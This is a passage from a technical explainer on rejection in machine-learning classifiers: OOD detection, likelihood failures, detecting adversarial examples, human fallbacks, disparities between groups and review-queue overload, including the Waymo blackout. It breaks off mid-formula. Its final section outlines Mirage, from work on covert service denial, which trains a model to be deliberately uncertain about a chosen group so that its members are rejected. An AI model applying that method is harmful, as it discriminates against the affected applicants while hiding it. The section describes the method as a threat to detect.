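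The failures were concentrated in a few difficult groups. For the image detector, the limit held in every trial where the new generators included at most one of the three hardest. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. For the machine sounds, nearly all the failures came from valves, on which the detector was barely better than chance. A certificate from a mixed calibration set applies to the average of that mixture, so the error rate for a single group can be much higher.

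### Carrying a cutoff to another scanner

Engineers can also set a cutoff to accept a certain share of cases, which requires scores but no labels. Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, tested how well such a cutoff carries over between devices, using two ultrasound images from each of 811 patients at a Brazilian cancer institute. For each of three scanners, they trained the classifier and set the cutoff on patients from the other devices, aiming to accept at least 90%.

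Coverage on the new scanners was somewhat higher than intended, at 92.5 to 95.9%. The error rate varied much more. With a logistic regression classifier and a cutoff on confidence alone, the system accepted about 93% of patients on both of the larger scanners. The published counts imply that 10.4% of the accepted predictions were wrong on one (31 of 297) and 17.6% on the other (68 of 386). Nazarov and colleagues caution that the scanners also differed in their patients and in how staff took the images, so the scanner may not be the cause.

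The change in coverage can also reverse a comparison between scores. On the first scanner, adding the disagreement between a patient's two images to the confidence score ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone. But at the cutoff carried over from the other devices, the combined score accepted nine more patients and three more errors, because the same procedure produced a more lenient cutoff on the new scanner.

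A hospital could correct the coverage with unlabelled images from its new scanner, but to promise an error rate it would need patients with confirmed diagnoses. The smallest of the three scanners had 67 patients. The system accepted 62 of them and misclassified 8 of those 62. From these cases, the lowest selective risk a hospital could promise with 95% confidence is about 22%, using the Clopper–Pearson bound. With no errors among the 62, it would still have been 4.7%.

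## Does rejection work on inputs unlike the training data?

Rejection is less reliable on inputs unlike the training data, because both the monitor and the base model have to extrapolate. The guarantee for a threshold certified on familiar cases no longer holds on such inputs, and the rejection score may stop ranking errors correctly.

Suppose a car with the loss-based traffic-sign monitor encounters a foreign sign outside the classifier's 43 classes, so any prediction is wrong. The monitor was trained only on losses from German signs, and its output depends on which of those the new sign resembles. If the sign is crisp and simple, the monitor may well accept the wrong prediction. Setting aside more training images wouldn't help if they came from the same roads.

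Softmax confidence has a related weakness, because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes. An image might have a 98% chance of showing an unknown sign, a 1.9% chance of showing a 30 limit and a 0.1% chance of showing any other known sign. A perfect classifier for the known signs would ignore the 98% and give the 30 limit a probability of 0.019/0.02, or 0.95. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that in some such cases no confidence threshold gives the right decisions.

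### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Many researchers have therefore built detectors for OOD inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue, like Jaeger and colleagues, that detecting OOD inputs is the wrong goal. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope. The scope depends on the model, while the usual definition of OOD depends only on the training data.

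In one example, brightening CIFAR-10 images cut a network's accuracy by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard at least four correct predictions for each error. It is also unclear how bright an image must be to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Even a dataset's official test images, which researchers by convention treat as familiar, can differ from the training images. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports such a mismatch in SVHN, a collection of house-number images that many of these studies use.

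Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had images altered to fool the network. They tested each pairing on two networks, for a total of 54 tests. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those images.

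In the tests with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because it accepted every familiar image that the network misclassified. In the tests with altered images, it caught an even smaller share and also rejected many correct predictions. Guérin and colleagues conclude that good out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety.

The 93% figure is probably too high for normal use, where unfamiliar inputs are rarer than in these tests. If 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and the base model misclassifies 5% of the other 9,900, the model makes 595 errors. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 from new classes, or 17%.

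OOD tests can also favour the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on the same 54 tests. One of them, Outside-the-Box, rejects an input if its internal features fall outside boxes drawn around the features of the training images. It caught the largest share of errors, but the share of OOD inputs it caught did not stand out. Drawing the boxes only around correctly classified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of rejections that were errors.

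### Reconstruction loss

Unlike the base model's cross-entropy, some losses need no label, so a monitor can compute them at runtime. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Its reconstruction loss compares the input $x$ with the rebuilt version $\hat x$, for example by

$$L_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$$

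An autoencoder usually reconstructs inputs like its training data well and others badly, so a high reconstruction loss suggests an unfamiliar input. This loss does not depend on the base model, so it can be high on an input that the base model handles correctly.

In *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, Kühne, März and Gühmann tested a rejection method that also uses the base model. It runs this classifier on both the original input and its reconstruction, and accepts the prediction only if the two predicted classes match. They compared this check with a fixed threshold on the reconstruction loss, set to accept 90% of the training examples. The table shows results for recordings of 25 spoken words and for handwritten digits recorded as pen movements. In the reversed case, one channel of the recording runs backwards.

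| Data | Threshold: coverage | Threshold: selective risk | Agreement: coverage | Agreement: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, unaltered | 55.3% | 1.9% | 91.0% | 1.5% |
| Words, strong noise | 0% | – | 89.3% | 1.5% |
| Words, one channel reversed | 13.0% | 2.6% | 82.3% | 1.6% |
| Pen digits, unaltered | 86.0% | 19.3% | 90.0% | 16.7% |
| Pen digits, strong noise | 0% | – | 44.7% | 42.0% |
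| Pen digits, one channel reversed | 15.1% | 60.0% | 59.8% | 72.6% |

Noise pushed every word recording above the rejection threshold, although the classifier could still recognise most of them. The threshold was too strict even for unaltered test recordings, probably because the autoencoder reconstructed its own training examples better than new ones.

The agreement check did much better on the words but failed on the pen digits. A pen recording has only two channels, so reversing one changes the shape of the digit. The classifier often gave the same wrong answer for the input and its reconstruction. The remaining error rate was 43%, compared with 9% for the fixed threshold, which rejected most of the reversed recordings.

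Kühne and colleagues suggest using the check when there are many classes, because two wrong predictions are then less likely to agree by chance. On images of handwritten digits with added noise, it caught 88% of the errors and discarded 1.9 correct predictions for each. They compared the check only with thresholds on reconstruction loss, so it's unclear whether it would beat softmax confidence.

The same idea works for numerical outputs, where the difference between the two predictions estimates the error. For predictions of the temperature of a car's catalytic converter, this estimate was off by an average of 0.63 °C on clean data and 0.67 °C when one input had 10 °C of noise. Delaying that input by two seconds raised the average to 1.26 °C, twice the clean-data value.

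### Likelihood

A generative model learns a probability density $p(x)$ for whole inputs, such as images. Its training loss is the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(x)$, which can be computed without a label. An obvious monitor would reject any input with a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then measured the likelihood of house numbers from SVHN. Researchers usually report this in bits per dimension,

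$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the image and a lower result means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39. An image has 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which makes the density of a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A monitor that rejected images with a low likelihood would therefore discard the familiar ones first.

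A model trained on Fashion-MNIST also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. The effect isn't symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than new pictures of house numbers.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. For new data with the same mean and variance $s^2$, the average log-likelihood is

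$$\mathbb{E}[\ln p(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The likelihood rises as the data's variance around the mean, $s^2$, shrinks, so data clustered near the mean get a higher likelihood than the training data. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximation, which predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images whatever parameters the model learns. Making images greyer also raised their likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five models did not help.

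Researchers have proposed several fixes. One exposes the generative model to unfamiliar images during training, and another penalises inputs on which several models disagree. A likelihood ratio divides an image's likelihood by its likelihood under a second model, trained on altered images, to cancel out simple properties such as smoothness. Other methods correct for how easily an image can be compressed, or measure how much its likelihood would rise if the model were adjusted to fit that one image.

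Some of these repairs are fragile. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) took models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them with images of house numbers at different brightness levels. A likelihood ratio based on blurred images ranked a random house number as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image 94.7% of the time. When the house numbers were 1.8 times as bright, this fell to 31.2%, which is worse than chance.

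Random network distillation was steadier. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with random weights, and uses the copying error as the score. The best version stayed above 94% at every brightness. But all these tests measured whether a score could separate two datasets, not whether it could find a classifier's errors.

### Motor control

Daniel Scholz, lead author of the work on the loss-based traffic-sign monitor, later tested OOD detectors with colleagues at Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that replaces a physical sensor by estimating the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. The team allowed it an error of up to 3 degrees.

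The researchers altered the inputs to imitate faults, such as noise, a constant offset (bias) or a delay, and measured how often each of four detectors raised an alarm. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, taking correlations into account. The diagonal distance is a variant that requires less computation and is based on how currents and voltages normally relate. Kernel density estimation (KDE) and the histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) both estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data.

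An ideal detector would flag an input only when the fault makes the estimated angle unreliable. The table shows the approximate share of inputs flagged at the strongest level of each fault.

| Fault | Alarms wanted? | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | KDE | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Yes | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Bias | Yes | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Delay | Yes | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
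| Gain (inputs scaled up or down) | No | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Brief faults, such as missing values | No | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

HBOS worked almost perfectly for noise, flagging about 0% of inputs without noise and 100% at the strongest level. But it also flagged 83% of inputs with a changed gain, a fault the network coped well with, and missed about a third of the inputs with a strong bias. The diagonal distance raised the fewest false alarms for gain but missed nearly all the biased and delayed inputs. When the motor's load changed, all four detectors eventually flagged nearly everything, but some already flagged many inputs at loads where the team wanted few alarms.

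The low rates for brief faults are weak evidence, because these faults affected only about 1% of the data. The other results may be too favourable, since the team tuned the threshold separately for each detector and fault. An engineer can't do that for a running motor without knowing which fault will occur. The team concludes that OOD detection alone may not be enough and recommends adding system-level checks, such as checks on gain, bias and delay.

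A small bias is hard to see in one reading but easy to see in many. An offset of a fifth of a standard deviation is lost in the normal variation of a single reading. In the average of 1,000 independent readings, it is more than six times the standard error. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, use this advantage by collecting a batch of runtime inputs and comparing its distribution with that of the training data. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

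$$D = \max_x \big| F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{runtime}}(x) \big|$$

They use such distances to estimate the base model's accuracy and suggest that a car ask the driver to take over if the distance is too large. The choice of distance matters, because on one artificial dataset two of the distances greatly overestimated a simple classifier's accuracy. A batch test also can't identify which predictions are wrong, and the system has to act on some inputs before the batch is complete.

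### Combining an error score with an OOD score

A system that meets both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs needs to reject both. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the base model is wrong on a familiar input $x$, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that accepting an error on a familiar input costs $a$, accepting an unfamiliar input costs $k$, and rejecting a familiar input costs $c$, where each cost already reflects how common that kind of input is. Accepting $x$ then contributes $a\,r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + k\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the expected cost, and rejecting it contributes $c\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the optimal rule, which is to reject when

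$$a\,r(x) + k\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c$$

Narasimhan and colleagues derive this rule with costs that add up to 1. If $k = 0$, it becomes Chow's rule. With $a = 0.5$, $k = 0.4$ and $c = 0.1$, the system rejects an input when $r(x)$ plus 0.8 times the density ratio exceeds 0.2. An input with a 15% probability of error and a density ratio of 0.1 scores 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the system rejects it, although neither term alone exceeds 0.2.

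Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the same kind of weighted sum for a system that must accept a minimum share of familiar inputs. They also prove that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the best rule from any amount of familiar data alone, because familiar examples don't show where unfamiliar inputs will fall.

Their method, POSCOD, therefore also uses unlabelled inputs recorded while the system runs, which are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. A second classifier learns to distinguish these recordings from the training data. If the two samples are equally large, $q$ is the probability it gives to "recorded", and $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs in the recordings, then

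$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{q}{1-q} - (1-\pi)\right)$$

The method also estimates $\pi$. It adds the two scores, whereas SIRC, an earlier method, multiplies them in a particular way. Franc and colleagues tested the newer method using five collections of unfamiliar images and a network trained on ImageNet. They averaged the selective risk on familiar images and the share of unfamiliar images accepted, over all acceptance levels, so lower values are better.

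| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Density ratio alone | SIRC, same two scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| NINCO | 13.6% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| iNaturalist | 9.4% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Textures | 12.2% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 11.1% | 15.7% | 9.8% | 6.5% |

The figure for the weighted sum was between 41% and 64% lower than for softmax confidence, while the density ratio alone did worse than confidence on four of the five collections. But half of the recorded inputs were unfamiliar, and these came from the same collection as the test images. The result therefore shows how much a system can gain after it has recorded a certain kind of unfamiliar input, but it doesn't show how the system will handle a kind it has never encountered.

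Narasimhan and colleagues also tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 on other kinds of unfamiliar images, and the results depended on the images. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that counts both kinds of error, so lower is again better. On house numbers, a version trained with random internet images scored 0.289, compared with 0.318 for softmax confidence and 0.223 for a combination of ready-made scores that needed no unfamiliar images. On one set of photographed scenes, the trained version did best, with 0.187, compared with 0.392 for confidence and 0.294 for the ready-made combination. A poor OOD score can also make the results worse than using confidence alone. On textures, another ready-made combination scored 0.461, compared with 0.350 for confidence.

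*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds, so the system accepts a prediction only if it passes both an out-of-distribution (OOD) test and a confidence test. Adding an OOD score to softmax confidence clearly helped with images very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on everyday objects. It helped little when the new classes resembled the familiar ones, and a person would probably find those cases harder to notice too.

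Part of this gain is automatic, because one of the two measures takes the best result over all pairs of thresholds on the test data, so adding a second score can never worsen the result. But an engineer has to choose the thresholds beforehand, and a poorly chosen OOD threshold would discard correct predictions.

Shin and Kim looked for a score that could supplement a network's confidence and needed only in-distribution data. They found that out-of-distribution (OOD) scores based on the network's internal features mostly duplicate the information in its confidence. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved one such score by 5.6 percentage points when used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

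In the tests on 385 combinations, they blended confidence with their own score. To compute this score, they remove the 512 main directions of variation from an image's features, then measure the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as drawings of familiar objects or objects photographed in unusual settings. These images still belong to known classes, so the result doesn't show that the blend would reject a foreign traffic sign.

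### Deliberately altered inputs

An attacker can make small changes to an input so that the base model gets it wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting such changes is closely linked to classifying the altered input correctly. Detection seems the easier task, and if it were, rejection would be an attractive defence.

Suppose a system classifies an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$, either rejects it or still classifies it correctly. The system can then be turned into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$. When the system rejects an altered image, the new classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for any image that the system accepts, and returns that image's class. The search always succeeds because the system accepts the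 original image, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one. Any accepted image it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the class must be correct.

The search is usually far too slow to run on a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier. It also doesn't rule out an efficient detector where no efficient classifier exists. But Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. A surprisingly good detector therefore warrants as much scepticism as a surprisingly good classifier.

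A claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

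So a rejection option should not be expected to protect a system against changes more than about twice as large as those a robust classifier could withstand. Even a detector that met Tramèr's definition would let an attacker force rejections, because the definition allows it to reject every altered image. The fallback therefore has to be safe even when an attacker triggers it.

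## What happens to the cases that are rejected?

A rejected case still needs a decision. For example, a doctor reads the scan, a second sensor reads the sign, or the car stops. The fallback can be wrong, slow or dangerous, but selective risk and the remaining error rate do not measure what happens after a rejection.

Let $H_{\text{model}}(x)$ be the expected harm if the system uses the prediction for input $x$. Let $H_{\text{fallback}}(x)$ be the expected harm if the fallback takes over, including any delay and extra work. Rejecting $x$ helps only if

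$$H_{\text{fallback}}(x) < H_{\text{model}}(x)$$

Chow's rule assumes that the penalty for rejection is the same for every input. In practice the penalty varies, and it is often highest for the inputs a monitor rejects, because images that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, suppose a person would be wrong on 2% of the 700 most trusted images, 15% of the middle 200 and 35% of the least trusted 100. The model's error rates on the same groups are 2%, 13% and 60%. Overall, the person would be wrong on 7.9% of the images, compared with 10% for the model.

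| Rule | Total errors expected from the person's average | Actual total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 100 |
| Reject the worst 100 | 48 | 75 |
| Reject the worst 300 | 38 | 79 |

A designer who knew only the person's average would reject 300 images and expect 38 errors, but the system would make 79. Rejecting only the worst 100 is better, because in the middle group the person makes 30 errors where the model would have made 26. Rejecting that group therefore adds four errors, even if we ignore the person's time.

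### How well do people handle deferred cases?

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied the task of deciding whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the images used to tune the system, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. A simulation using the volunteers' earlier labels suggested that having a person label 1% of the images and the model label the rest would be more accurate than either alone.

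The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online to label 80 of the deferred images. With no information about the model, the participants were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop may come from using different people. The researchers had also chosen the images so that the model was wrong on half of them.

People and the model also tended to fail on the same images. When participants did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the model classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it misclassified. The model was right on 57.7% of all deferred test images. Weighting the participants' results by that figure gives an accuracy of about 60%, so handing these images to a person would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points.

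### The message that comes with a rejection

Each participant saw some images with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both. The deferral note alone raised participants' accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult image.

People were less accurate overall when they were shown the prediction. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with no message, while incorrect ones lowered it by 8.7 points. People already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so those had less room to help.

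A deferral note can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians simulated cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

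The table covers only the conditions for which the system withheld predictions or would have done so.

| What the clinician saw | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the normal level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had first confirmed that it did not mean this. They could also see the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the condition whose prediction was withheld. This could not have happened to Bondi and colleagues'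 participants, who answered only one question per image.

The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. More experience with such tools might reduce this increase, though the two groups also differed in age and profession.

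Most evaluations of deferral combine a model's predictions with decisions that people made earlier, without AI. In this study, such a simulation would have predicted 62% accuracy on the deferred conditions. To estimate $H_{\text{fallback}}(x)$, engineers need to test people on the rejected cases while showing them the message they will see in use.

### When rejection widens the gap between groups

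Rejecting predictions can make a system more accurate on average but less accurate for some people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube because they are already being treated. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

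Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the threshold became stricter. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of all inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the model recognises hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

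Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which combines confidence and correctness in one number. For two classes, they convert the highest probability $p$ into a confidence of

$$\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and 1 at $p = 0.88$. The margin $m$ is $\kappa$ for a correct prediction and $-\kappa$ for a wrong one. A threshold $\tau$ rejects every prediction with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which leaves an accuracy of

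$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 in the majority group and $-0.25$ in the minority group. A threshold of $\tau = 1$ then has these effects:

| Group | Share of inputs | Accuracy before | Coverage | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 84% | 52% | 96% |
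| Minority | 10% | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 50% | 91% |

The threshold removes most of the errors in the majority group because few of that group's wrong predictions are confident. In the minority group, the confident predictions that remain are wrong more often than right. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy started above 50% and lowers it if it started below.

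A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind. Jones and colleagues compared each threshold with a reference that accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but picks them without regard to group. On all five datasets, the worst-performing group did worse under the real threshold than under this reference.

They also derive a condition for avoiding this in the first few rejections. If the worst group has an error rate of 30% and everyone else 10%, predictions from the worst group must be rejected at least three times as often. When the threshold is just above zero, about half of the rejected predictions in each group are wrong, so a group with three times the error rate needs three times the rejection rate to remove the same share of its errors. This condition rarely held in their simulations with normal distributions.

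One remedy is to train the base model to minimise its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. When Jones and colleagues did this, the groups had similar accuracies before rejection, and rejection improved them at similar rates. The method needs group labels during training, which engineers may not have.

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, instead adjust the scores of a trained classifier to meet chosen limits on group differences and on how often it rejects cases. Meeting those limits requires only unlabelled data, but the accuracy they can guarantee depends on the original classifier. For models that predict a number, *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) requires that every group's error fall as the model rejects more cases. The paper proves that a standard uncertainty score meets this requirement if the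 model's features capture everything group membership reveals about the outcome.

Lower error rates don't guarantee equal treatment. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), methods that could abstain made fewer errors, but methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

### Who ends up in the review queue?

The monitor can also reject some groups more often than others, as with the three rare traffic signs that the loss-based monitor never accepted. These differences can be small. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will answer questions, with a target rejection rate of 20%. The models rejected 19–22% of predictions for each gender category. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5–8 to 22–29% in years 9–11, probably because older students get harder questions.

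In the breast-ultrasound study by Nazarov and colleagues, the monitor rejected cancers more often than benign findings. Its confidence cutoff was set on separate patients to accept at least 90% of cases. It accepted 94.1% of the benign cases but 83.4% of the malignant ones. Malignant cases made up 32.7% of all patients and 57.9% of the cases sent for review (44 of 76).

This could be good, since doctors reviewing the queue would find cancer in more than half of the cases. But it also means that patients with cancer are more likely to wait for a second reading, so a slow review would harm them most. The system accepted another 46 malignant cases and confidently classified them as benign, so it missed more cancers than it sent to the queue. A hospital that tracked only overall coverage, which was 90.6%, would see neither problem.

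### When rejections arrive together

A fallback that works for one case can fail when many arrive at once. Suppose a clinic can review 50 cases a day, and the monitor rejects 40 on a normal day but 300 on one day when a scanner malfunctions. The bad day leaves 250 cases unreviewed, and with room for only 10 extra cases a day, the clinic needs 25 days to catch up. Yet the average over a 30-day month is about 49 rejected cases a day, which is within the clinic's capacity. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore sets a workload limit for each working period instead of one for the whole dataset.

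On large platforms, even a tiny rejection rate creates a lot of work. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If the software sent one post in a thousand to a person, each reviewer would get 4,000 a month. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds work badly because the number of posts and the number of available reviewers both fluctuate. At busy times, a fixed threshold causes long delays, and at quiet times it leaves reviewers idle while the software makes avoidable mistakes. Their algorithm sends a post to review only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay this causes. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

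Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to a language model backed by human experts. Suppose each waiting question costs $w$ per time step, and the experts finish one question per step with probability $\mu$. The expected waiting cost of clearing a queue of $b$ questions is then

$$D(b) = \frac{w\,b(b+1)}{2\mu}$$

The last question in a queue of length $b$ therefore adds a loss of $wb/\mu$. If $w = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.5$ and the review itself adds 0.1, the total loss is 0.12 for a question that joins an empty queue and 0.5 for the twentieth in line. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong is worth sending to an expert when the queue is empty, but not when 19 others are waiting. New arrivals would also have to wait behind it, which can raise the loss further.

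Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, but the studies of wildlife photographs and respiratory failure give good reason to doubt this. Their rule also accepts riskier answers when the experts are busy. That may be reasonable for a question-answering service, but a vehicle that cannot determine whether a junction is clear should not drive on just because its operators have a long queue.

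### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some replies and added to congestion.

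According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals.

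SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the outage. The company's phone line for emergency services also became overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes.

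Staffing for the average number of requests fails here because a single event affects all the cars. Suppose 800 cars each have an independent 1% chance of needing help in any minute. About 8 requests then arrive per minute, and very rarely more than 20. If a blackout raises every car's chance to 10%, about 80 requests arrive per minute, and a team that can handle 20 falls behind by about 60 each minute. Waiting is also a poor fallback at a junction, because a stopped car obstructs others and does more harm the longer it stays.

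Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it can react sooner, and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars request confirmation less often. Fewer requests shorten the queue, but the cars then act on more of the software's decisions without confirmation, which is safer only if those decisions are good enough. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has relative to the size of its fleet.

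### Rejection as a way to refuse service

An operator can also misuse rejection deliberately. A lender that openly turned down applicants from a certain group might break the law. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the lender could instead make its model uncertain about those applicants. The system would then reject the predictions, and the applicants would face long reviews or extra demands until many gave up.

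Their demonstration, called Mirage, retrains a model with two losses. Outside the chosen group, training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Inside it, training pushes the probabilities towards a nearly even split that still slightly favours the correct class. With $C$ classes and a small number $\varepsilon$, the target for the correct class is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

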